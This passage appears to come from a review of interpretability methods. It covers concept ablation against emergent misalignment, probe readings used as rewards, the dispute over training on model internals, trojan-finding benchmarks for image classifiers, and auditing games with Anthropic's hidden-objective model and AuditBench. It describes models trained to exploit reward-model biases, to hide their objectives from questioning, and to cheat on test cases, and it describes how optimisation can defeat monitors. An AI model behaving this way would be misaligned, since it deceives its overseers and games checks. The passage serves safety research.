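For example, the vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting twice that direction from the vector leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction.

Removing the component is different from adding λE to the loss. The later layers never receive the removed component, so changing it doesn't affect the loss, and the derivative in that direction is zero. Fine-tuning therefore gains nothing by strengthening or weakening the concept along those directions. A low reading along them afterwards would be poor evidence of success, because the model could have learned the concept in some other form. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or a different tool.

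*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, which had 24 and 32 billion weights. CAFT requires a new SAE for each model and a person to interpret its features. Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early, which requires neither. In their experiments, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. They acknowledge that CAFT achieves a better trade-off between alignment and task performance. However, they found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and nobody has shown that CAFT works at that size.

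Removing anything from a model's activations might disrupt what it learns, so it also matters whether the effect depends on the particular directions removed. Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion weights, using directions found without an SAE. He found these by running identical answers through the model after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and taking the main differences in the activations. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when he removed these directions throughout. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.

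But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. The intervention may therefore have blocked learning from that data altogether, which is less impressive than changing how the model generalised from it. Nadaf worked alone and tested one model, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a related method to predicting patients' deaths from clinical notes. During fine-tuning, blocking SAE features related to artefacts in the notes improved the predictions. As a control, blocking the same number of mortality-related features made the predictions worse, so the choice of features mattered here too.

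*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to ablating concepts. First, someone has to know in advance which concept to remove, which is hard when a problem is unexpected, as emergent misalignment was. Second, ablation removes the concept everywhere, even where the model has a legitimate use for it. For instance, a coding model might need some representation of malicious intent to recognise an attack.

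Their alternative is to fine-tune the model twice. After the first attempt, they find the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by a pair of vectors u and v. They then discard that model and start again, this time removing the pattern from every gradient g:

g → g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern g contains. This stops fine-tuning from adding to the pattern but leaves the original weights alone. On a coding model with 32 billion weights, it eliminated the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the improvement on the task.

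Other evidence suggests that editing gradients is less reliable than this. When Nadaf removed his directions from the gradient instead of the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the change. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, also warns in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that removing a chosen direction from the gradient will eventually fail if the data require the model to learn the concept. The results may differ because Nadaf took his directions from the model before fine-tuning, whereas Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from what fine-tuning changed. Writing insecure code also doesn't require malice, so their method may not have removed anything the data required the model to learn.

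CAFT's results also vary with the target. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports using it on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights to prevent the biases that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves in activations. The researchers removed five directions based on the average difference that fine-tuning had made, but this reduced the biases only modestly.

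Even where ablation seems to work, a model that scores well on standard questions may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three other remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. Some of the resulting models gave no misaligned answers on the usual evaluations but did when the prompt contained a cue related to the original training. Nobody seems to have run the same test on CAFT.

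### Probe readings as a reward

CAFT uses the tool's findings to choose what to remove. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire instead trained a model to get a better reading from the tool. They wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to state fewer falsehoods, or hallucinations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to write text that earns high rewards.

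Someone has to supply the reward, and checking long factual answers is expensive. Prasad and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, pick out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these judgements, and built the rest of the system around the probes:

1. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
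2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a reply.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
4. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma supplies.

The reward is the product of the scores for each part, so a reply has to score well on every part to get a high reward. A correction that scores 0.9 from the probe but 0.2 for legibility gets a reward of at most 0.18.

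The main safeguard is that the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma with the original weights, not those of the model in training. The model in training can affect its reward only through the text it writes, so changing its activations without changing the text does not raise the reward.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but retraining accounts for only part of that:

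| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its answer made the model more accurate afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims | 13 |

These figures also depend on generating 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted into its answers, so roughly half the benefit was available without reinforcement learning.

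The probes provided information that was hard to get in other ways. When the original Gemma wrote 256 candidate replies, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher if the probes were used to choose among them than if Gemma graded them itself. Gemma's activations were evidently a better guide to which corrections were good than its written judgements were. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

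Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the model had reduced its errors through a shortcut, such as making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU.

They then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model. The claim-checking probes were never used in the reward, so there was less reason to expect them to degrade. When the probes ran on the trained model's own activations, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of all false claims. With corrections inserted into the answers, those figures were 85% and 56%.

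The reward probes are the harder test because training had optimised the model against them. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 replies, first with activations from the frozen copy and then with activations from the trained model. The proportion of successful corrections and retractions was almost the same in both cases. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of 360 steps, and the researchers say further training could plausibly change the result.

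A more serious weakness is that Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the same mistake, training will reward the model for it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. A grader that had not labelled the training data would have been a better check.

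### The dispute over training with model internals

Goodfire's plans started an argument among AI safety researchers in 2026. Many of them hope to use interpretability tools after training to find out whether a model is deceptive or has unwanted goals, as auditors of language models try to do. A post titled *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades that technique. One reply adds that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply helps only if the developer correctly understands all of the parts, because the optimisation pressure moves to whatever the developer has missed.

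Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the CAFT paper, defended this kind of research in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*. He argues that some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals than using its behaviour. For example, a developer might want to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason, not only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. He also points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat its internals differently before anyone has done the experiments.

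He is more hopeful about methods like CAFT because of his view of when it is likely to work. If a model can do well in training only by getting around an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model could learn a different, acceptable lesson from the same data, the intervention only has to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn than the acceptable one. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

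The best reply to Nanda is that it isn't inconsistent to be stricter about training on a model's internals than on its outputs, because of the evidence each leaves available. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still inspect its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If they train on that too, they can still inspect its activations. Once they have also trained on the activations, they have no independent evidence left to check whether bad behaviour that seems to have gone really has.

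Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If a simple linear probe stops working, a more flexible probe or a new one trained on the finished model might still work. He worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, because this pushes the model toward being unreadable by any probe, not just by one. He also questions how much developers would lose, since he doesn't yet trust any existing lie detector and regards the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental.

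That last point is weaker than it looks, because the tools could be much better in a few years, and a developer who is used to training on them might then have nothing to audit with. But it does mean the loss would be small today, which favours doing the experiments now, on models that nobody depends on.

The two sides are closer on research than on commercial use. One critic said he objected to Goodfire possibly helping leading AI companies train on internals, not to research on the question. Nanda was fairly sure this wasn't Goodfire's main plan, and thought such methods would be too much trouble to fit into the companies' training systems soon. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to a reward would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be easier, so technical inconvenience is not much of a safeguard. Critics also worry that companies may adopt a useful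 method unless someone has already shown that it damages oversight.

### Keeping a tool out of training

Goodfire's essay proposes using some tools in training and reserving others for testing. A natural way to divide them is by speed. A tool used in training has to run on every example, so it must be fast, whereas a developer tests a model only occasionally and can use a slower tool. A developer could use SAEs to guide training, for instance, and test the result with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

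Keeping some tools out of training works only if they can fail independently of the tools used in training. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent features, which limits how different any two of them can be. A linear probe and an SAE both look for directions in the activations, so a probe kept out of training may add little if the training used an SAE at the same layer. This is the case where the second tool raised the developer's confidence by only one point. Goodfire is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can detect more complicated patterns, but it describes all such solutions as hypothetical.

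Nanda lists much the same gaps. He doesn't know whether training against a probe would also break an activation oracle, whether a new probe would work after training against a frozen one, or how much safer it is to use a probe's reading only as a reward, without computing gradients through the probe. Prasad and colleagues' results are relevant to the last two questions, but they studied factual errors, which an outside grader can check. To study a property such as deception, developers would need to plant the problem in a model themselves, so that they knew whether it was still there when the probe's reading fell.

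## Finding planted flaws in an image classifier with several tools

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a flaw in a network and checking whether the tool finds it. Stephen Casper and several co-authors did this with an image classifier in 2023. Casper cites the result to support his case for a toolbox of interpretability methods.

### The argument for a toolbox

Casper observes that interpretability tools differ in their built-in assumptions, or priors, about what an explanation looks like. For example, a tool that searches for a small patch of pixels is unlikely to find a flaw that depends on the texture of the whole image. A tool that returns only real photographs can't show a pattern that no photograph contains. He concludes that no tool will be best in every case, and that people can use several together because few of them conflict.

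He also argues from the history of engineering that big improvements usually come from applying several techniques at once. Image classifiers improved quickly on ImageNet because researchers combined batch normalisation, residual connections, deeper networks and careful tuning. In 2017, Hessel and colleagues combined existing improvements to one reinforcement learning algorithm in an agent called Rainbow, which greatly outperformed earlier agents.

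These examples are encouraging, but they differ from interpretability because the parts of a classifier are trained together, and a single accuracy score shows whether adding another part helped. Someone with pictures from nine interpretability tools has to decide which ones to believe.

Casper also wants to limit the toolbox to tools that need few resources, are easy to automate and have been proven on useful tasks, because every extra tool adds to the time and resources needed to make a system safe. We can't conclude from the argument about priors that any particular tool meets this standard. Even if no tool is best in every case, some may be worse than another in every case that matters.

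### How the experimenters planted the flaws

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so a trojan resembles a bug that normal testing misses, except that the experimenters already know what the flaw is.

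They altered a small part of the training data and trained the network on it for two more passes.

| Type of trojan | Change to the training data | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images and change the label | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redraw 1 in 3,000 images in a new texture and change the label | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
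| Natural feature | Relabel about 1 in 1,500 images that already contain a certain object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The experimenters blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not just learn to react to sharp edges. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but was meant to have no effect on other objects. To teach the network this distinction, the experimenters also added the trigger to images of other classes and left their labels unchanged. The network's accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

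### Attribution tools against an edge detector

The first test gave 16 attribution tools a large advantage, because each tool received images that already contained a patch trigger and only had to highlight the part that caused the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues measured how closely each tool's scores matched the patch's true location in 100 images. They did this for the ResNet-50 and a second network, a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans.

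The baseline was a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the network's output changes, beat it consistently. Five other tools slightly outperformed the edge detector on average.

This is a poor result for attribution, and the task was easier than real debugging. Attribution can't help an engineer find what triggers a bug unless they already have images that trigger it, and then they can often find the common feature by looking at the images.

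### Nine tools and a thousand people

Feature synthesis doesn't need images that contain the trigger, because it constructs an input that produces the target answer. Casper and colleagues compared seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones:

- **Feature visualisation**, in four versions. Two visualised the output neuron for the target class and two visualised neurons in the layer before it. One version of each built the picture from waves (Fourier), and the other used a small image-producing network (CPPN).
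- **TABOR**, a security tool designed to reconstruct small triggers.
- **Adversarial patch**, which adjusts the pixels of a patch until it causes the target answer in many different images.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA)**, which make such patches with an image generator, so that they look more like real objects. RFLA-Perturb adjusts the generator's activations for each patch. RFLA-Gen, one of the new methods, retrains the generator so that it can produce many patches.
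- **SNAFUE**, the other new method, which makes RFLA patches and then searches a large collection of real images for ones that the network represents in a similar way. It pastes the best matches into other images and keeps those that most often cause the target answer.

For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Each tool had 100 participants, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

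| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
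| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The results partly support the argument about priors. The output-neuron CPPN method was the best single tool for patches, and RFLA-Perturb was the best for natural features. But both Fourier methods did no better than chance overall. RFLA-Perturb beat them on all eight patch and natural-feature trojans, so on this evidence neither Fourier method is worth including in a toolbox for this task.

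None of the tools reliably revealed the style trojans. TABOR's 27%, though above chance, is weak evidence that its pictures helped, because people don't guess evenly when a picture is unhelpful. They may all choose the option it happens to resemble, which gives a high score on some questions and a score near zero on others. TABOR scored 45% on one style trojan and 3% on another.

The natural-feature trojans were the easiest to find with the best tools, even though their triggers worked least often. How reliably a flaw shows up is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to find.

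The experimenters also tried to automate the test with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its average score for each tool was between 6% and 21%, so they concluded that human trials were still the best standard. That is a drawback for a toolbox whose tools are supposed to take few resources to evaluate.

### How much showing all the pictures helped

Participants who saw everything were right 49% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw only RFLA-Perturb. The paper acknowledges that this difference is not statistically significant, but later descriptions have been less careful. Casper's post calls the study an excellent example of several tools beating individual ones, and *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a follow-up contest, also reports that combinations did better than any single method.

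For every trojan, the combined display did worse than the best single tool. RFLA-Gen alone let 86% of participants identify the donut trigger, but only 45% did so when they saw all nine sets of pictures. For the strawberry patch, the figures were 69% and 35%. The combined display still included the useful pictures, but participants probably couldn't tell which ones to trust.

If someone had known in advance which tool to use for each trojan, the average would have been 72%. This figure is too high, because choosing the highest of nine scores afterwards also picks up lucky guesses. Still, it suggests that the tools together could have helped more than the combined display did.

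### The arithmetic of combining tools

Suppose that two tools each find half of the flaws. If the two tools' misses are independent, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they find 75%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second tool adds nothing and together they still find 50%. In the best case, each finds what the other misses and together they find everything. For tools that find shares p and q,

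found by at least one = p + q − (share found by both)

which equals 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) when the tools are independent.

In the trojan study, RFLA-Perturb found 6 of the 12 trojans and the output-neuron CPPN method found 5, counting a trojan as found if more than half of the participants identified it. Two independent tools with these success rates would find 8.5 between them on average, but these two found 7. Both missed the strawberry patch and all four style trojans. When the nine tools were used separately, at least one of them found each of the 8 patch and natural-feature trojans, but none found a style trojan. When participants saw all the pictures at once, they found only 6, the same number as with RFLA-Perturb alone.

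Using more tools also produces more false alarms. If two tools each raise a false alarm on 10% of sound models, at least one of them will do so on 19% of sound models when the alarms are independent, and on 20% when they never coincide. With nine independent tools, the share rises to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Adding tools can therefore give a developer so many false alarms that the warnings are no longer useful.

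A developer can reduce false alarms by acting only when both tools flag a model, but this misses more flaws.

| Rule | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flagged models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one tool | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Act if either tool raises an alarm | 75 | 171 | 30% |
| Act only if both do | 25 | 9 | 74% |

The best rule depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm. A suspected trojan of the kind in this study is easy to check. If a tool's output suggests that forks make the network answer "cicada", a researcher can paste forks into a few dozen images and see what the network answers. Researchers can then use suggestions from many tools, because a bad one wastes only a few minutes. A claim about a model's goals, for example, would be harder to check, so each false alarm would take more work.

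The study could not measure how often these tools raise false alarms, because every question about a trigger involved a real trojan and participants had to choose one of eight answers. Measuring false alarms would have required including classes without a trojan and allowing the answer "none".

### The 2024 competition

A competition based on the benchmark ran from September 2023 to March 2024, with an $8,000 prize pool. According to the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could try to beat the 49% record with a new method, identify four more natural-feature trojans not revealed in the paper, or both.

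Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of RFLA-Gen that took into account how the trojaned network's predictions differed from a clean network's. Style trojans remained hard to find. For any two of the four featured entries, each did better than the other on at least one trojan.

The triggers of the secret trojans turned out to be a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries guessed at them:

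| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Right | Basket | Right | Right |
| SNAFUE | Right | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Prototype Generation and FEUD each missed a different trojan, so together they found all four. A majority vote of the five methods would also have given the right answer for every trojan, without anyone having to know which method was best, though four trojans are too few to show that voting is reliable. Such a vote would have combined five conclusions from teams that had already interpreted their own tools' output, whereas the combined display in the survey required people without any training to make sense of 90 pictures.

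SNAFUE's mistakes suggest that a tool can confuse a class's ordinary associations with a planted trojan. The carrot trojan made the network answer "drum", and SNAFUE guessed a barrel. The potted plant trojan made it answer "punching bag", and SNAFUE guessed boxing gloves. The Prototype Generation team also reported that the features the network had normally learned for a class tended to hide the trojan.

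Comparing the trojaned network with a clean one helps remove these ordinary associations. In the competition, this comparison was available to both methods that found all four secret trojans, which may explain part of their success. But someone investigating a real model often has no clean version to compare it with.

FEUD also combines tools, but in sequence. It synthesises a rough trigger, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to produce a more realistic version from the picture and the description. It finished second in the main contest, and Casper, Yun and colleagues judged its pictures the most realistic. However, chaining tools can lose information at each step. SNAFUE, which also works in sequence and begins with RFLA patches, averaged 39% in the original survey, compared with 47% for RFLA-Perturb alone.

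### Using the tools outside the benchmark

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, applied their competition method to chest X-rays. TextCAVs turns a phrase into a direction v in the network's activations, with the help of a model that relates text to images. It then calculates how much the score for a class would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = ∇f · v

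where ∇f is the derivative of the class's score with respect to the activations. The user can test a new idea by typing it, without collecting example images.

Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on ordinary data and another on biased data, in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how sensitive each network was to them. For a collapsed lung, 44 of the biased network's top 50 sentences mentioned devices, compared with 13 of the ordinary network's. Only 2 of the biased network's top 50 related to a collapsed lung.

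A test set with the same bias would have hidden the problem, since the biased network did better on it than on the normal test set. However, Nicolson and colleagues had planted this flaw too, and they needed a comparison to detect it. Even the ordinary network had 13 mentions of devices, so it would otherwise be hard to say how many should cause concern.

Casper and colleagues have used SNAFUE to find flaws that nobody planted. They searched 5,000 pairs of classes that a smaller network, ResNet-18, tended to confuse. They found that a picture of a cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and that pictures of young children could make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. In 19% of cases, the best real images caused the intended mistake at least half the time. The method was much less successful with unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network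 mistake clothing for vehicles or traffic signs, only 1 of 1,000 images worked that often.

Members of the team that built FEUD also worked on TrojAI, a much larger trojan-detection programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when there are other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, as feature synthesis does. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but it needs far more computing.

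This is a good case for having both, provided that developers use the fast method where it works. Running the slow method only on models that the fast one flags would save money, but any flaw that the fast method misses would stay hidden. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough, and they also recommend checking where data and models come from and monitoring models in use. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, so good results on image classifiers may not carry over.

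### What the benchmark doesn't test

Every combination in the benchmark uses only post hoc tools on a network not designed to be readable. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about adding intrinsic tools, though Casper's argument covers both. In the same post, he asks how much people could learn by using several post hoc tools on a network trained with several intrinsic ones, and recommends finding out.

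The benchmark would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant the same 12 trojans in an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, then show people the pictures that the same tools produce for each network. They would have to check that the triggers worked equally often in both, because a trojan that the adversarially trained network had barely learned would be harder to find regardless of how readable the network was.

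Adversarial training might help some post hoc tools more than others. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, it made plain gradient ascent produce recognisable pictures, so it might help the Fourier methods most. RFLA might gain little because it already gets realistic pictures from an image generator. In that case, the intrinsic tool would partly replace a better post hoc tool instead of adding to it.

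Planted trojans are also easier to find than many real bugs, since a network tends to learn a very strong link between trigger and answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that results from 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey may depend on details of the study's design. An intrinsic tool that helps with strong links might not help with subtler ones.

TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and can't see or control the training. Such an organisation could retrain the model to make it easier to interpret, but retraining might weaken or remove the trojan it wanted to find.

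## Auditing language models with many tools

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a language model and see who finds it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it. The researchers call this an auditing game. Auditing games are a more realistic test of Casper's toolbox argument than image classifiers are, because AI companies investigate their own models for unwanted goals before releasing them.

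### How Anthropic planted the objective

The objective involved reward models. Developers often train a language model on people's preferences between its answers. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that did this systematically and hid that it was doing so.

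Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the three stages of the original training:

1. The model learned from invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models. These said, for example, that reward models favour unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations.
2. Further training taught the model to act on the biases. The researchers left five of them out of this stage.
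3. Adversarial training taught the model to keep the objective secret. With image classifiers, this term meant training on altered images, but here it means training on attempts to extract a confession.

The secrecy fit the objective, because one of the invented biases gave very low scores to answers that admitted training might have flaws. The rebuilt model also exploited the five biases that the second stage had left out, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

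### What each tool contributed

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of the four teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four found the objective. Because the teams with the weights also had the data, the result can't show which mattered more. Later experiments provide more evidence about the individual tools.

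Direct questioning was of little use on the replica. An automated questioner could get the model to confess before adversarial training, but almost never afterwards, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

Indirect prompts worked better on the original model. In user persona sampling, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In third-person sampling, the auditor has the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves oddly. The training against confessions hadn't covered these formats. Marks and colleagues found information about the biases in 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the third-person texts.

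Even at those rates, an auditor who takes many samples is likely to get a leak, but still has to notice it. If the samples are independent, 100 user messages have a 70% chance of including at least one leak (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), and 20 third-person texts have a 91% chance (1 − 0.886²⁰). Neither method worked on the replica after adversarial training, so their success probably depends on the details of training.

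Searching the training data has a special advantage in this game because the researchers planted the objective by writing documents about it. An auditor who finds those documents has nearly found the answer. If a goal emerged unintentionally in training, the data might contain no such documents.

The SAE in the original game had a similar advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the invented documents. For the replica, Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that was not trained on them. They looked at the 20 features most active at the token introducing the assistant's reply. One of these was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it quoted a country's population or encouraged people to vote.

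An auditor would hope to find a link like this, but a label based on the feature's normal behaviour would have been misleading, because in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody played an auditing game with the replica, so it isn't clear whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

Human auditors can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play the original game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

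Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, which helps explain why several separate attempts did better. But four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include a right answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If many agents together reached only 42%, either they tended to fail on the same occasions or the step that combined their findings missed some right answers. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the results may be too favourable.

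### AuditBench

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which gives four models per behaviour.

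Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. To learn to conceal it, half imitated transcripts with the confessions edited out. The other half also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them confess less often.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

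Some of the tools needed no access to the model's internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. With text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. These tools also included user persona sampling and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that turns short instructions into long conversations.

Other tools did use the internals. They included SAEs and activation oracles, as well as the logit lens, which shows what tokens the model would predict if a middle layer were its last. Two tools used steering, which changes an activation vector a to

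a + sv, where v = a₁ − a₀

Here a₁ and a₀ are the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one with an honest response and one with a dishonest response, and s sets the strength.

Sheshadri and colleagues also made scaffolded versions of three tools, in which a second language model writes varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits |
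|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| No additional tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Adding a tool didn't reliably improve the audit, and some tools made it worse. Three sampling techniques didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they raised its success rate by 16 to 22 points when another model wrote the prompts.

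The tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

The stronger training penalised only the models' outputs, not the readings of any interpretability tool, but the tools that read internals still lost their advantage. It isn't clear whether the readings became less informative or the agent made worse use of them. Either way, a developer can't assume that a tool will stay useful just because nobody trained against it.

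### Why useful evidence didn't always help

*AuditBench* calls this problem the tool-to-agent gap. In separate tests, some tools produced accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour, but agents with those tools did no better at identifying it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons.

Agents often did not use the tool they were offered. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, for example, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often started the model's response with words it would probably have written anyway, which revealed little.

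Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test Petri's suggestions, such as a drive for self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never considered.

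Agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. Its active SAE features related to competitive programming were a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this cheating. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, but agents mistook this for a tendency to flatter.

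People in the trojan study who saw the pictures from all nine tools seem to have had similar trouble deciding which ones to trust. The gap may narrow as agents improve, since they should get better at choosing tools and forming hypotheses.

One remedy is to run separate audits and combine their conclusions. *AuditBench* didn't test this, but its figures for two behaviours show why it could help:

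| Behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 audits | 41 of 64 audits |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 audits | 37 of 64 audits |

If audits succeed independently, two chat audits would find the first behaviour 46% of the time, while a mixed pair, with one audit of each kind, would find it 74% of the time. The mixed pair would do slightly worse on the second behaviour, at 97% instead of nearly 100%, but much better on average. These two behaviours are a favourable example because the paper chose them to show how the tools differ. Two audits would also produce 20 guesses for someone to check.

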